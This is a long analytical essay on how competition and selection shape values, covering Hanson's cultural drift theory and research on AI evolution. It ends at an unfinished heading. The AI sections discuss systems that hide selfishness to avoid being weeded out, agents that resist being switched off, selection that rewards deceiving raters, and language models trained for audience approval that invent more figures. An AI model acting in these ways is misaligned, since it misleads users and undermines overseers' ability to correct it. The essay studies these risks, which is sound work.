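The arguments so far treat good values as a competitive disadvantage. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), argues that competition produced many of our values. He starts with plankton. Many kinds coexist, even though they compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. When one kind becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks and it doesn't replace the rest.

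Millidge thinks competition rewards cooperation. Groups beat isolated individuals, so selection favours feelings that hold groups together, such as affection, and feelings that lead people to punish cheats, such as anger. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why repeated meetings matter. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray, and a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5. In a single meeting, betrayal scores higher. But if they meet ten times, and a betrayed player never cooperates again, constant cooperation gets each player 30 points, while a player who betrays from the start gets 5 + 9 = 14.

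According to Millidge, this works only if the agents have roughly equal power, something to gain from one another, good communication and memories of past dealings. There must be some risk of cheating, or they won't need values that guard against it. They must also be unable to calculate the best move in every case, so that they rely on general rules such as not stealing.

Advanced AI systems might not meet these conditions. One might become more powerful than all the others combined, or two systems that each have a single narrow goal might have little to trade. A system that could work out exactly when cheating would benefit it would have no use for a rule against cheating. But AI systems might cooperate more easily than people do, because they could share thoughts directly, remember every past betrayal and inspect one another's minds for signs of deceit.

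Critics who commented on the talk doubted that such cooperation would be worth much in itself. One argued that agents who cooperate because it benefits them will betray their allies once it no longer does, even if cooperation has become a habit, and that such cooperation isn't friendship. Another said that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but a world of only corporations would be dead. A third pointed out that humans have cooperated mostly with others of similar power and have treated other animals far worse.

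Millidge claimed only that competition can produce goodness and that it did so in human evolution. He conceded that it doesn't always do so, and that future cooperation might not include humans. His argument gives some reason to expect future agents to cooperate, but much less reason to expect them to enjoy cooperating or to care about anyone too weak to be useful.

These arguments mostly rest on the assumption that competition will try out every possible kind of mind. According to a reply from 2026, ruthless minds would probably win such a contest, but the world is not heading for one. Computing power is expensive and developers build on existing systems, so they will probably explore only a tiny fraction of the possible designs. The first AI system far more capable than humans would then be recognisably related to present ones, such as Anthropic's Claude. If that's right, the values developers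 give to present systems could matter a great deal. But those values would have influence only while later systems stayed close to the original designs, and in a long competition later systems would have both time and reason to move away from them.

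## Is the present danger too little selection?

Selection may now be too weak, at least for the norms that whole societies share. The economist Robin Hanson holds this view, even though he has described space colonists using up one star system after another to stay ahead. He still expects competition to shape the far future, but he thinks our civilisation will probably decline over the next few centuries because almost nothing weeds out its harmful norms, and that much of what people value about it will disappear too. He calls this process *cultural drift*. *My Culture Posts*, his index of his writing on the subject, lists more than fifty posts between October 2023 and February 2025.

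Biologists use "drift" for changes that happen by chance. Hanson uses it for any change that selection doesn't keep in check, including changes that people campaign for, so drift in his sense can move steadily in one direction.

### Why companies adapt and shared norms may not

In Ivan's interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson begins by distinguishing traits that can vary within a group from traits the whole group has to share. Two animals can breed only if they have certain features in common. Competition within a species can't do much to change those features, so they change mainly because some species flourish and others die out. Companies have shared features too. If a firm makes everyone document their work the same way, an employee can't test whether another way is better. Only competition with firms that have different rules properly tests the rule.

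Hanson thinks this competition between groups matters more than people expect. He says that industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few big ones, and that most life today descends from species in fragmented habitats, such as rivers and coral reefs, which hold many small species. He couldn't recall in the interview how large the biological effect is. The evidence from industry has other possible explanations. For example, small firms might be more common in young industries, where more remains to be discovered.

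Business methods can still vary widely. A shop can change how it orders stock without asking anyone, and its rivals will copy the change if it works. Hanson accepts that technology and business practice are improving at record rates. Norms about marriage or schooling are harder to test, because people feel strongly that everyone should follow them. His example is organ donation, evidently for payment, which he says only Iran allows. Iran could do so well that other countries copy it, but no other country is trying its own version. Once a norm covers the whole world, no society is left whose success could show that the norm was a mistake.

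### Four conditions

Hanson compares a culture to a car on a winding road. The driver will be fine if the car is slow, the bends are gentle and the steering works. In the same way, selection can keep cultures suited to their circumstances if there are many of them, if bad norms seriously harm the cultures that hold them, and if neither the circumstances nor the cultures change too fast. He thinks all these conditions held in 1700 and that none of them hold now.

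Cultural variety has fallen furthest. By Hanson's count, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures in 1700, each with about a thousand people who mostly looked after themselves. Governments then turned peasants into citizens of one or two hundred nations, often by force, each with a common language and common schools. Over the last century, he says, the elites of those nations have merged into a single global culture. When Ivan asked how to measure the loss of variety, Hanson replied that the hard part is deciding which differences count. He ignores food, clothes and festivals because they hardly affect which groups grow. He would accept that there are perhaps ten cultures today, still far fewer than before.

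Having many cultures protects against bad luck. Suppose each culture has a 10% chance in any century of adopting a norm that ruins it. A world with one culture then has a 65% chance of ruin within ten centuries. If there are ten independent cultures, and the survivors replace those that fail, the chance that all ten fail in the same century is one in ten billion. But if the ten copy one another's norms, they are hardly safer than one. Some of Hanson's readers point to the rivalry between China, the West and militant Islam, or to online communities with very different customs. Hanson answers that members of online communities still have to live under the same laws as their neighbours, but this doesn't apply to China, which has its own laws.

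Selection pressure on cultures has weakened because people are richer and safer. A village in 1700 that adopted a harmful marriage custom might not survive the next famine, and its neighbours would absorb what was left. Cultures now rarely die, and Hanson's best modern example is the suppression of parts of Austrian culture after the First World War. Differences in fertility still favour some cultures over others, but they take generations to have much effect.

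Circumstances also change much faster. Hanson says the world economy used to double about every thousand years and now doubles in less than twenty. Over a 30-year generation, an economy that doubles every thousand years grows by 2%, while one that doubles every twenty years almost triples. A norm about family size takes at least a generation to affect population size, and by then the conditions that people adopted it for have gone. This seems to me the most secure part of his case, because it doesn't depend on how anyone counts cultures.

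Finally, cultures have begun to change themselves on purpose. Peasants tried to do what their parents had done, but around 1900, according to Hanson, artists and intellectuals started to treat cultural change as a good thing, and high schools brought together enough young people to form their own movements. In surveys he has run, the young win at least three-quarters of their conflicts with the old. He wouldn't mind if these movements aimed at what helps a society last, but he thinks they mostly respond to other things, so their changes are close to random in how they affect its survival. He offers less evidence here. A movement can succeed because it has noticed a real failure that older people had got used to, and he doesn't say how often that happens.

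On his account, rich societies have faced weak selection before, but not when almost everyone belonged to the same society. *What If Culture Is Unstable?*, his post from October 2023, proposes that societies that become large, rich or dense tend to drift into dysfunctional customs and then slowly collapse. *Our Eight Great Contests* adds that farming-era empires rose and fell in cycles of about 300 years, apparently often because their norms decayed from within.

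### What falling fertility shows

Hanson's main evidence is that people in rich countries have too few children to replace themselves. He finds this hard to explain as anything but a failure to adapt, since healthy species don't usually shrink in times of peace and plenty. He suggests mostly cultural causes. Long education delays parenthood, pensions have replaced children as security in old age, grandparents live too far away to help, and contraception lets people have sex and marriage without babies. He was struck that so many separate trends lower fertility.

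In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay he wrote after the interview, Ivan reports that the United Nations projects that the world's population will peak around 2080 and then slowly decline. Hanson expects insular groups with large families to replace the shrinking majority. His examples are the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews, and the Amish, Christian communities that limit their use of modern technology. He says the Amish have doubled every twenty years for over a century and now number 400,000. If that growth continues, he thinks they will dominate in another couple of centuries.

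That timeline is a little too fast. Ten more doublings over 200 years would make 410 million Amish, about 5% of the world if everyone else still numbered 8 billion. The Amish would equal everyone else combined in two centuries only if the rest of the population also began to decline steeply now. The table gives the number of years until the two groups are equal, starting from 400,000 Amish and 8 billion others.

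| Amish doubling time | Others stay at 8 billion | Others halve every 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 286 years | 204 years |
| 30 years | 429 years | 268 years |
| 40 years | 572 years | 318 years |
| 60 years | 857 years | 390 years |

These figures show that a culture can keep very high fertility for a century inside a rich country, and that a tiny group can overtake everyone else within a few centuries without converting or conquering anybody. But they don't show that the Amish can double another fourteen times. Some of Hanson's critics argue that such groups depend on the society around them for defence, medicine and trade. He replies that both groups lived for a long time beside neighbours no more advanced than they were. But a few hundred thousand farmers can rely on other people for defence, and 400 million would find that much harder. Growth on that scale could also force the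 changes in work and schooling that lowered fertility elsewhere.

Hanson's historical parallel is early Christianity, which he says took over the Roman Empire by doubling every twenty years for three centuries. But Christians won many converts, while the Amish grow almost entirely by having children and keeping them in the community. Retention therefore matters as much as birth rates. Suppose each Amish couple raises six children. If one leaves, the community grows to two and a half times its size in a generation. If four leave, the remaining two only replace their parents, and the community stops growing.

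Even a group whose descendants multiply may not pass on its culture. Ivan mentions an estimate that 10% of Americans descend from the *Mayflower* Puritans, and very few of those descendants live as Puritans. Readers of Hanson have suggested that liberal branches could likewise split off from the Amish and grow into a new majority much like the present one.

We also can't tell from birth rates why fertility fell. If people's desires haven't yet adapted to birth control, as Bostrom thinks, selection is working normally but slowly. Hanson agrees that selection will eventually raise fertility again, but he worries about what would disappear in the meantime.

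### How selection might return

If Hanson is right, the population falls first, then the economy, and then innovation slows to a halt. He expects liberal values to weaken next, because other countries copied liberal countries for being the most successful and would have less reason to once there was no innovation to gain. He expects a decline like Rome's, after which another civilisation takes over. He considers the Amish and the Haredim good and reliable people, but they don't value open inquiry, which he most wants to keep, and he thinks democracy and equality between the sexes would also be at risk if they took over. Their civilisation might then grow rich, merge into a single culture and fall too.

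The link from population to innovation is probably the weakest part of the forecast. In a simple version of the models Hanson relies on, each researcher produces new ideas at a steady rate. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year forever, all future research adds up to only 100 years' worth at today's level. Ivan notes that Charles Jones, the economist whose paper Hanson cites, says his results are not a forecast. Ivan also quotes the anthropologist Rob Boyd, who thinks that universities and laboratories have made innovation less sensitive to population and that 10 billion people is already a lot. He would worry more about a population of 100,000. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

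AI might also do the research. Hanson grants that cheap AI at about the human level could keep the economy growing if people can build it before the decline goes too far. Ivan thinks Hanson is too pessimistic about how soon that will happen, and Hanson has since become somewhat more hopeful. But *Our Eight Great Contests* warns that AI systems would probably still suffer from cultural drift, because they would also have shared norms, and something would have to keep those norms adaptive.

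Selection could also return through capitalism, which Hanson regards as the strongest evolutionary process anyone has found. He divides human behaviour into what he calls, in scare quotes, "good" (obeying and enforcing shared norms) and "evil" (competing in ways those norms discourage). He argues that "evil" has usually driven evolution and has changed "good" to suit it. Foragers became cleverer by plotting against one another while they praised sharing. War shaped the cultures of the farming era, and religions came to support war. In the early industrial era, norms changed to let money into more areas of life. Since then, first nations and then activists have held capitalism back, but he expects it to win in the end.

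This history is suggestive, but it consists of a few cases that Hanson chose and described himself. A century in which norms held capitalism back is also a large exception. It's unclear whether more capitalism would raise fertility, since the richest market economies have some of the lowest birth rates, and employers and advertisers compete with children for their parents' time. A firm can be very good at making profits even if its workers have no children.

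### Ways out

Hanson compares people today to passengers on a ship heading for an iceberg, who can fight for control of the wheel or get into the lifeboats. The lifeboats are communities insular enough to keep their own norms. Ivan points out that launching more of them would be hard. Children tend to join the majority unless their community is insular, and most people regard insular communities as cults. National laws also cover much of what such a community would need to do differently.

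To change course, Hanson would let markets run things that norms now keep out of them. He suggests for-profit governments, or investors who pay parents to raise children, presumably for a share of what the children later earn. He would also allow foundations that reinvest everything they earn, which he says a British court prevented in the late 1800s because people feared control by the dead. Such foundations would grow until they had so much to lend that interest rates fell to the growth rate of the economy, and investors would then care far more about the distant future. A million dollars a century from now is worth about $7,600 today at 5% interest, and about $138,000 at 2%.

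This might cure short-sightedness, but it wouldn't make investors want what other people want. Capitalism also runs most things in Scott Alexander's Ascended Economy, where companies trade with one another and benefit nobody. Hanson says a capitalist package could preserve some of what people find precious, if they are lucky.

*Our Eight Great Contests* proposes a different remedy. A large group would adopt a measurable goal that it could hold sacred and that a collapsing civilisation couldn't reach, such as the date when a million people live in space. It would pursue this goal through *futarchy*, Hanson's system of government in which people choose goals and betting markets judge which policies will achieve them. The goal would have to be well chosen, since a million people could live in space and be miserable. If the remedy worked, planning would replace selection, which suggests that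 Hanson cares more about having some way to correct mistakes than about selection itself.

Hanson has good reason to look for a substitute, because selection between peasant cultures worked through famine, disease and war, which nobody should want back. In October 2026, he opened a post called *Directed Culture Trials* by warning that civilisations may keep rising and falling until people find ways to drive adaptation without mass death and fragmentation.

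### Maladapted for whom?

Hanson calls low-fertility culture "maladaptive", which sounds like a criticism. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to a talk he gave in 2024, raises the question of whose problem this is. If the Amish replace liberal societies, selection has worked as it normally does. All the losses Hanson mentions, such as liberty and technology, are losses by the standards of the culture that is disappearing. He could simply say that illiberal groups are growing and that this is bad.

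Hanson answered that this is the idea. He said that we value things about our culture that a very different one would discard, and that looking from outside helps us see the threat. He added that the fall of a global culture would do damage almost everywhere. So "maladaptive" describes what won't last, and his readers have to supply the judgement that losing it would be bad, as they did with the conditional advice of his social Darwinism. But the theory adds to the complaint about birth rates. If he's right, defeating illiberal opponents in politics won't be enough, because the winners' norms will keep drifting too.

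Ivan suspects that Hanson's argument is circular. Hanson thinks our culture is dying because it resists selection, yet he wants to save parts of it from selection. These views are consistent if the parts he wants to save aren't the ones that lower fertility. Hanson advises people to choose the few things they care about most and combine them with habits that will last. Open inquiry might survive among people who marry young and have four children, but it might not if it depends on the long education that delays parenthood. Ivan mentions monasteries as the usual way to keep learning alive through a dark age. Monks did this without having children, but they depended on a society that did have children.

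### Ideas that win without anyone dying

Hanson measures selection largely by which cultures survive, but ideas can also compete within people's minds. The blog page *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) uses this competition to explain low fertility without any drift. It treats ideas as *memes*, pieces of culture that spread by copying and compete with genes for a person's time and energy. When people learned mostly from their parents, an idea that prevented its holders from having children died with them. Now that people learn mostly from peers and strangers, such an idea can spread if it leads its holders to put their energy into passing it on instead of having children. On this view, selection is strong, but it favours ideas at the expense of the people who hold them.

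This is a better explanation than random wandering for why so many trends push fertility down at once. Hanson could accept most of it, since he claims only that nothing keeps these changes in line with the group's survival. But the two accounts lead to different advice. If low fertility comes from ideas that compete too well, more competition between ideas will make it worse. Tying an idea's success to the fate of the people who hold it, as the insularity of the Amish does, would help.

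Persuasion can also correct people's mistakes without their dying out, as it did for most of those who stopped believing slavery was acceptable. One of Hanson's readers argues that people revise their values when they find that two of those values conflict, and that this is how cultures improve. Hanson doubts that coherence helps much in choosing basic values. He seems right about the harms that worry him most, since a society's norms can be consistent and still leave it with half as many grandchildren as grandparents.

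A culture can persist solely by persuading outsiders to join, as long as other groups supply the children. Medieval cities, for example, had more deaths than births and survived on migrants from the countryside. According to one reader of *Hanson-Caplan*, a conversation Caplan posted, Caplan took it for granted that Western culture is winning because it is better. Western culture does attract people from all over the world. Hanson's prediction is about a later period, when the only remaining source of newcomers is communities that don't let their children leave, so both men could be right.

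### Could people just fix it?

Scientists can now work out which crops to plant, so people no longer have to learn this through famine. People might similarly correct harmful norms by noticing the harm and changing the norms on purpose. Hanson's readers have suggested longer lives, better fertility treatment and artificial wombs, but he thinks these changes are too small to stop the decline. He thinks governments are unwilling to pay to raise birth rates, and doubts that they lack ideas for doing so.

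That may change as the harm becomes obvious. Population decline is slow and easy to measure, and governments have hardly begun to treat it as an emergency. If low fertility is the only serious problem, a large and expensive programme to help parents might be enough, without any need to rebuild cultural evolution. Ivan says that loneliness, drug addiction and mental illness are "perhaps" other signs of drift. They are certainly bad for people, but it is unclear whether they make a culture less likely to last, and people have become healthier and richer over the same period.

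Hanson would reply that harmful norms can take generations to show their effects, so the absence of other clear cases proves little. This is true, but it also makes his theory hard to test, because any visible damage counts as evidence of drift and a lack of damage can be explained as a delay. Until somebody specifies what a well-adapted modern culture would look like apart from its birth rate, the argument depends almost entirely on evidence about fertility.

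### Keeping options open

Someone could doubt Hanson's whole forecast and still want many cultures. The 2025 chapter *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution* favours variation and competition as protection against premature lock-in, in which some values become fixed before anyone can tell whether they are right. Hanson wants variety so that some culture will survive. On the lock-in argument, variety would be worth having even if a uniform world could last for ever, because that world might have mistaken values and never correct them. If people in 1700 had locked in their values, they would have fixed many norms that almost everyone now rejects.

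Variety helps with this only if people compare the results by some standard besides growth. Two countries that treat prisoners differently can learn from each other by looking at what happens to the prisoners, but if they look only at which country ends up larger, they will learn only which practices spread.

Competition also tends to reduce the variety it needs. Ivan remarks that by about 1870 every state had concluded that the British were winning and should be copied, which is why men all over the world wear suits. The peasant cultures whose loss Hanson regrets disappeared partly because unified nations were stronger than collections of villages. Anyone who wants many cultures to go on competing will need something other than selection to stop the winners from absorbing the losers.

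## Does selection already shape how AI systems behave?

Selection already shapes AI systems, because developers and customers copy some of them and abandon others. People still make most of these choices, so the process is more like breeding than natural selection. But breeding can also produce traits that the breeder didn't intend. In one set of experiments, researchers trained language models (AI systems that produce text) to win over an audience, and the models usually became slightly less honest, even with instructions to stick to the facts.

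### Why competition might favour selfish machines

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, argues that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, because natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour.

He supports the first premise by arguing that AI meets Lewontin's three conditions. Companies, armies and private users want different things from AI, so there will be many different systems. New systems resemble old ones because developers modify or imitate what already exists, and even systems trained from scratch reuse earlier designs and data. Some systems also spread faster than others, as Chrome did when users left Internet Explorer, and Microsoft's newer browser now runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

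To support the second premise, Hendrycks imagines companies that tell their AI agents not to break the law, and a less careful company that tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law". The careless company's agent can do everything the others can, plus some profitable things they refuse to do, so it will generally do better and rivals will copy it. An agent that only appears useful can also spread, because people reward agents they believe are useful. One that is awkward to switch off will tend to stay on, and none of these agents needs to intend any harm.

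Hendrycks also argues that competition has been eroding safety for decades. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess two decades later, was far stronger and could learn other games, but its decisions are much harder to explain. This shows that developers will give up a property they value to get better performance. It is weak evidence about selfishness, since AlphaZero is more opaque than Deep Blue but no more selfish.

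Whether AI systems already behave selfishly depends largely on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks says that when an AI system automates a task and leaves someone jobless, this is often selfish behaviour, whatever the system intends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also calls AI systems selfish when they help people build more intelligent but less understandable systems. By this standard, selfish AI is already common and will plausibly become more so. Examples of automation don't support the much stronger prediction that AI systems will fight to stay switched on.

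### Breeding or natural selection?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from reproducing. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release, and will presumably try to weed out any that seem deceitful or hungry for power. Human selection doesn't make AI safe, however, since people also breed fighting dogs, and an army could select for lethal machines.

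Boudry and Friederich add that AI development differs from evolution in nature because developers borrow ideas from rivals, redesign whole systems at once and can partly predict what a change will do. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) similarly distinguishes Darwinian evolution, in which selection acts on existing models, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models inherit what earlier ones learned.

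The Price equation, which both Hendrycks and later critics of simple evolutionary analogies use, shows how selection and redesign combine:

change in a trait's average = effect of selection + average change from parent to offspring

Suppose that 10% of AI systems mislead customers and that these get 20% more copies than the rest. Selection alone would raise their share to 0.12 / 1.02, or about 11.8%. If developers find and correct a fifth of the misleading copies before release, the share falls to 9.4%. If they correct only a tenth, it rises to 10.6%. A trait can therefore spread even while developers are working against it, and this is more likely if the trait is hard to detect.

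Boudry and Friederich discuss a system that hides its selfishness to avoid being weeded out. They argue that it must already be selfish to want to do this, so an argument that relies on such a system comes close to assuming its conclusion. That seems right for a system that schemes, but deception can also begin without a motive. A system that happens to exaggerate may spread because its users like what it tells them.

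Boudry and Friederich also doubt that market competition must make technology more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safety and regulators enforced it. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, contrary to some early predictions. They concede that AI will be harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its workings are so opaque, though breeders selected for the traits they wanted without knowing anything about DNA.

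The comparison with airlines works best for harms that customers notice and suffer themselves, such as plane crashes. But a shopper may never discover that an advertisement was misleading, and false news can harm people who never read it. In those cases, customers may reward a trait that a careful breeder would want to remove.

### What would make AI go feral?

A domestic animal goes feral when it regains control of its own reproduction. AI systems would have to copy themselves without human supervision to do the same. They would become subject to natural selection if the copies also varied and had to compete for things like computing time and money. Most computer viruses copy themselves but don't vary. Somebody could set up this competition among AI systems deliberately, or accidentally release systems that can copy themselves and vary.

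If this happened, Boudry and Friederich would agree with Hendrycks that selfish AI was likely. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as much as in nature. He is less convinced by the rival argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will seek to survive because survival helps it achieve its goals.

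Boudry and Friederich also think that AI systems able to redesign themselves would escape blind selection, because they would plan their own evolution. This doesn't seem to follow, since a carefully planned design can still lose out to one that spreads faster.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a case in between. Each AI program designs its own successors, but people still do the selecting, as a breeder would, by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants receive.

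In this model, a program's own success matters less in the long run than its line's ability to keep designing successful programs. Suppose one program earns enough computing power for ten successors, but its line then grows by only 10% a generation. Another program and all its descendants have two successors each. The first line is ahead for three generations, but by the fourth it has about 13 members and the second line has 16.

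Harris finds that fitness need not rise over time, because a program might design worse and worse successors. But if fitness has an upper limit, and every program has some fixed minimum chance of starting a line that keeps its design, the population ends up with the fittest design it can reach. This is dangerous if programs can gain fitness by fooling people. Suppose a program's rating is the sum of its real ability and its skill at deceiving the raters. An honest program with an ability of 10 then gets a lower rating than one with an ability of 9 and a deception score of 4, so selection favours deception as well as ability.

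Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on a well-defined task instead of by human judgement. This could work for proving theorems, but it is hard to think of a comparable task for giving honest advice. The result is also mathematical rather than empirical, and the programs in the model can't communicate or adjust their designs to what people do.

Even without a breeder, selection doesn't always favour destruction. In the simulations from *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), simple programs have to evolve both social behaviour and the ability to copy themselves, and each step uses energy. When the programs could gain energy only by solving tasks together, they converged on strategies that didn't involve destroying one another. But the experimenters had set up the simulations to reward cooperation, so Millidge's critics could raise the same doubts here.

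### Training models to win

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford tested whether selecting for approval makes language models less honest. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, speeches for real election candidates and social media posts about real news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

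For each product, candidate or story, a language model wrote two versions of a text. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of twenty people, who chose between the versions and gave reasons. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. This is selection on a very small scale, because it acts on texts from one model rather than on a population of rival systems.

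The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new examples of each task. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time. After training with text feedback, Llama won about 56% of the time in sales and 55% in elections, while Qwen won 57.5% on social media but barely more than half in sales. GPT-4o checked the texts for harmful content, and the table shows how often it found any before and after that training.

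| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in speeches | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

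Across both training methods, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. The clearest increase was in Qwen's posts, where disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's misleading sales pitches increased by only about three in 1,024, which could easily be noise, since three checks of the untrained model found anywhere from about 18 to 26 in 1,024. Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation, so gaining popularity didn't always require less honesty.

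The labels also cover some fairly mild behaviour. "Disinformation" meant any figure that wasn't in the source, such as saying a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. Populist language, such as "take back", can be divisive without being false.

Dishonesty seems to explain very little of the models' gain in sales, although El and Zou describe their results as a bargain in which models give up good behaviour for success. Llama won about six percentage points more often, but the extra misleading pitches made up only 0.3% of the total, so they could explain at most 0.3 points of the gain. If GPT-4o detected most of the misleading pitches, a company could delete every one and keep nearly all of its advantage. For Qwen's posts, extra disinformation could explain at most about three points of the 7.5-point gain.

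The experiments nevertheless count against relying too heavily on domestication. El and Zou controlled every step, and no model copied itself. The models still invented more figures, because the researchers had selected for popularity and merely told the models to be accurate. When they tried to train GPT-4o-mini in the same way, OpenAI's system rejected the election task but accepted the similar sales and social media tasks.

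### What can a simulated audience show?

A simulated audience can show which texts appeal to readers at first sight. To check this, El and Zou asked 38 people to compare pitches for 49 products. The participants chose the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly as often as the simulated shoppers had. (The test treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about two dozen, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.)

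But the human test didn't measure honesty. At the rate in the table, about one of the 49 pitches would have been misleading, which is far too few to show whether people prefer to be misled. The test also covered only sales, so nobody knows whether real users would have liked Qwen's invented figures.

The simulated people also couldn't look up a claim, return a faulty product or avoid a seller who had cheated them before. Honesty often helps people by building their reputation, and a single choice between two texts leaves that out. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims, and that the models may simply have learned to match the audience's style. The second is a real possibility because one language model plays all twenty people.

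The side effects of selecting for approval also depend on whose approval it is. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience of characters described only by facts such as age, education and income. The models still won more often after training. Misleading pitches increased by 18% on average and populist language by 19%, but disinformation in speeches didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6%.

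An audience of simulated shoppers may become more realistic as people start letting AI assistants shop for them, because real sellers would then be competing to persuade language models. These assistants could check sellers' claims much more thoroughly than the simulated shoppers did, if their developers built them to.

### When institutions no longer need people

Domestication also depends on what the breeders want, and the breeders here are the companies and governments that control AI, which are competing with one another. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this competition could turn institutions away from human interests even if every AI system followed its instructions.

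They think institutions serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to do the work. Pay for labour has made up around 60% of the American economy for over a century, and workers spend their wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. This need gave states a reason to educate their citizens and extend political rights.

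If AI systems could do all this work better and more cheaply, institutions that kept people in charge would fall behind those that didn't. Companies could grow by serving other automated companies, much as in Alexander's Ascended Economy, and governments could raise taxes and keep order with little help from citizens. People would also have less power to object, because strikes don't work when nobody needs the strikers' labor. A government could share out the profits from AI, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

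Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which have less need to tax their citizens and can become less responsive to them. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. But even the most oil-rich governments have always needed human soldiers and police, so no existing country shows what would happen if that need disappeared too.

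The same argument applies to culture, where harmful ideas have tended to disappear along with the communities they destroyed. If AI systems can also produce ideas and pass them on, harmful ideas could survive without people to hold them.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of a pattern that has already spread in this way. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Although nobody had planned it, models from other companies, including Llama 3.1, could then adopt a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. Developers now usually adjust their public models to prevent this, which is deliberate selection against an unwanted trait.

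The larger forecast is much harder to test. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while companies and armies still needed large numbers of people, those people would keep much of their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions. Those figures would show how much institutions still need people, but researchers would also have to check whether institutions were treating people worse.

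## What would it take to stop selection from deciding?

To stop selection from deciding the future's values, people would have to change which agents spread and enforce that change on everyone who could gain by ignoring it. Bostrom thinks only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could do this. Assadi also considers binding agreements among many powers, and defences so strong that nobody has to keep up with rivals. But a power able to hold back selection might become a permanent tyranny or preserve its founders' mistakes forever, so stopping selection could be worse than letting it continue.

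### Keeping dangerous agents from arising

If some agents keep time for music and friendship while others devote everything to growth, those devoted to growth will take over. Bostrom sees only two remedies. People could prevent agents without these eudaemonic traits from arising, or change conditions so that eudaemonic agents spread best.

Prevention looks feasible as long as new variants come only from copying errors, which computers can detect and correct. Engineers could encrypt a self-copying machine so that any random change would almost certainly break it. But agents also change when they learn, grow up, gain new abilities or combine modules from different minds, and nobody can foresee all the results. Ruling out every dangerous change might require banning experiment and enhancement, and Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself.

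Bostrom also makes the simpler objection that some people alive today would upload if they could, make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to make more. Their copies would eventually dominate even if no new variant ever arose. Prevention would require these people to disappear from the population, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to bring that about. He calls prevention a non-starter as the main strategy, though he would accept laws against specific dangers, such as powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

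### Changing what is fit

Laws and customs already influence who thrives, so Bostrom denies that changing them on purpose would mean "helping the weak and unfit". A government could ban uploads from outsourcing their mental functions, but this would waste resources, because outsourcing is often the most efficient way to do a job. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that remain eudaemonic. Uploads would then outsource only the tasks where the gain exceeds the tax.

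In the earlier example, an upload paid eight hours' wages a day for computer time. One that worked ten hours could save for copies, but one that spent two of those hours playing could not. If the two kinds are equally common, a tax of one hour's pay on each ten-hour worker funds a subsidy of one hour's pay for each player. Both kinds then save an hour's pay a day and multiply equally fast. If the ten-hour workers outnumber the players nine to one, a tax of only 0.2 hours' pay funds a subsidy of 1.8 hours' pay, which again makes their savings equal. Protecting a rare way of life can therefore be cheap for everyone else.

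Deciding who qualifies is harder. An upload could claim the subsidy for two hours of "play" that was really job training, and selection would favour uploads that were good at passing off work as play. Tax inspectors would need to tell whether an agent was doing something for its own sake, which is already difficult with people.

Bostrom would leave harmless or useful agents alone and tax only those that reduce the total resources available to eudaemonic ones.

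### Why not leave it to the market?

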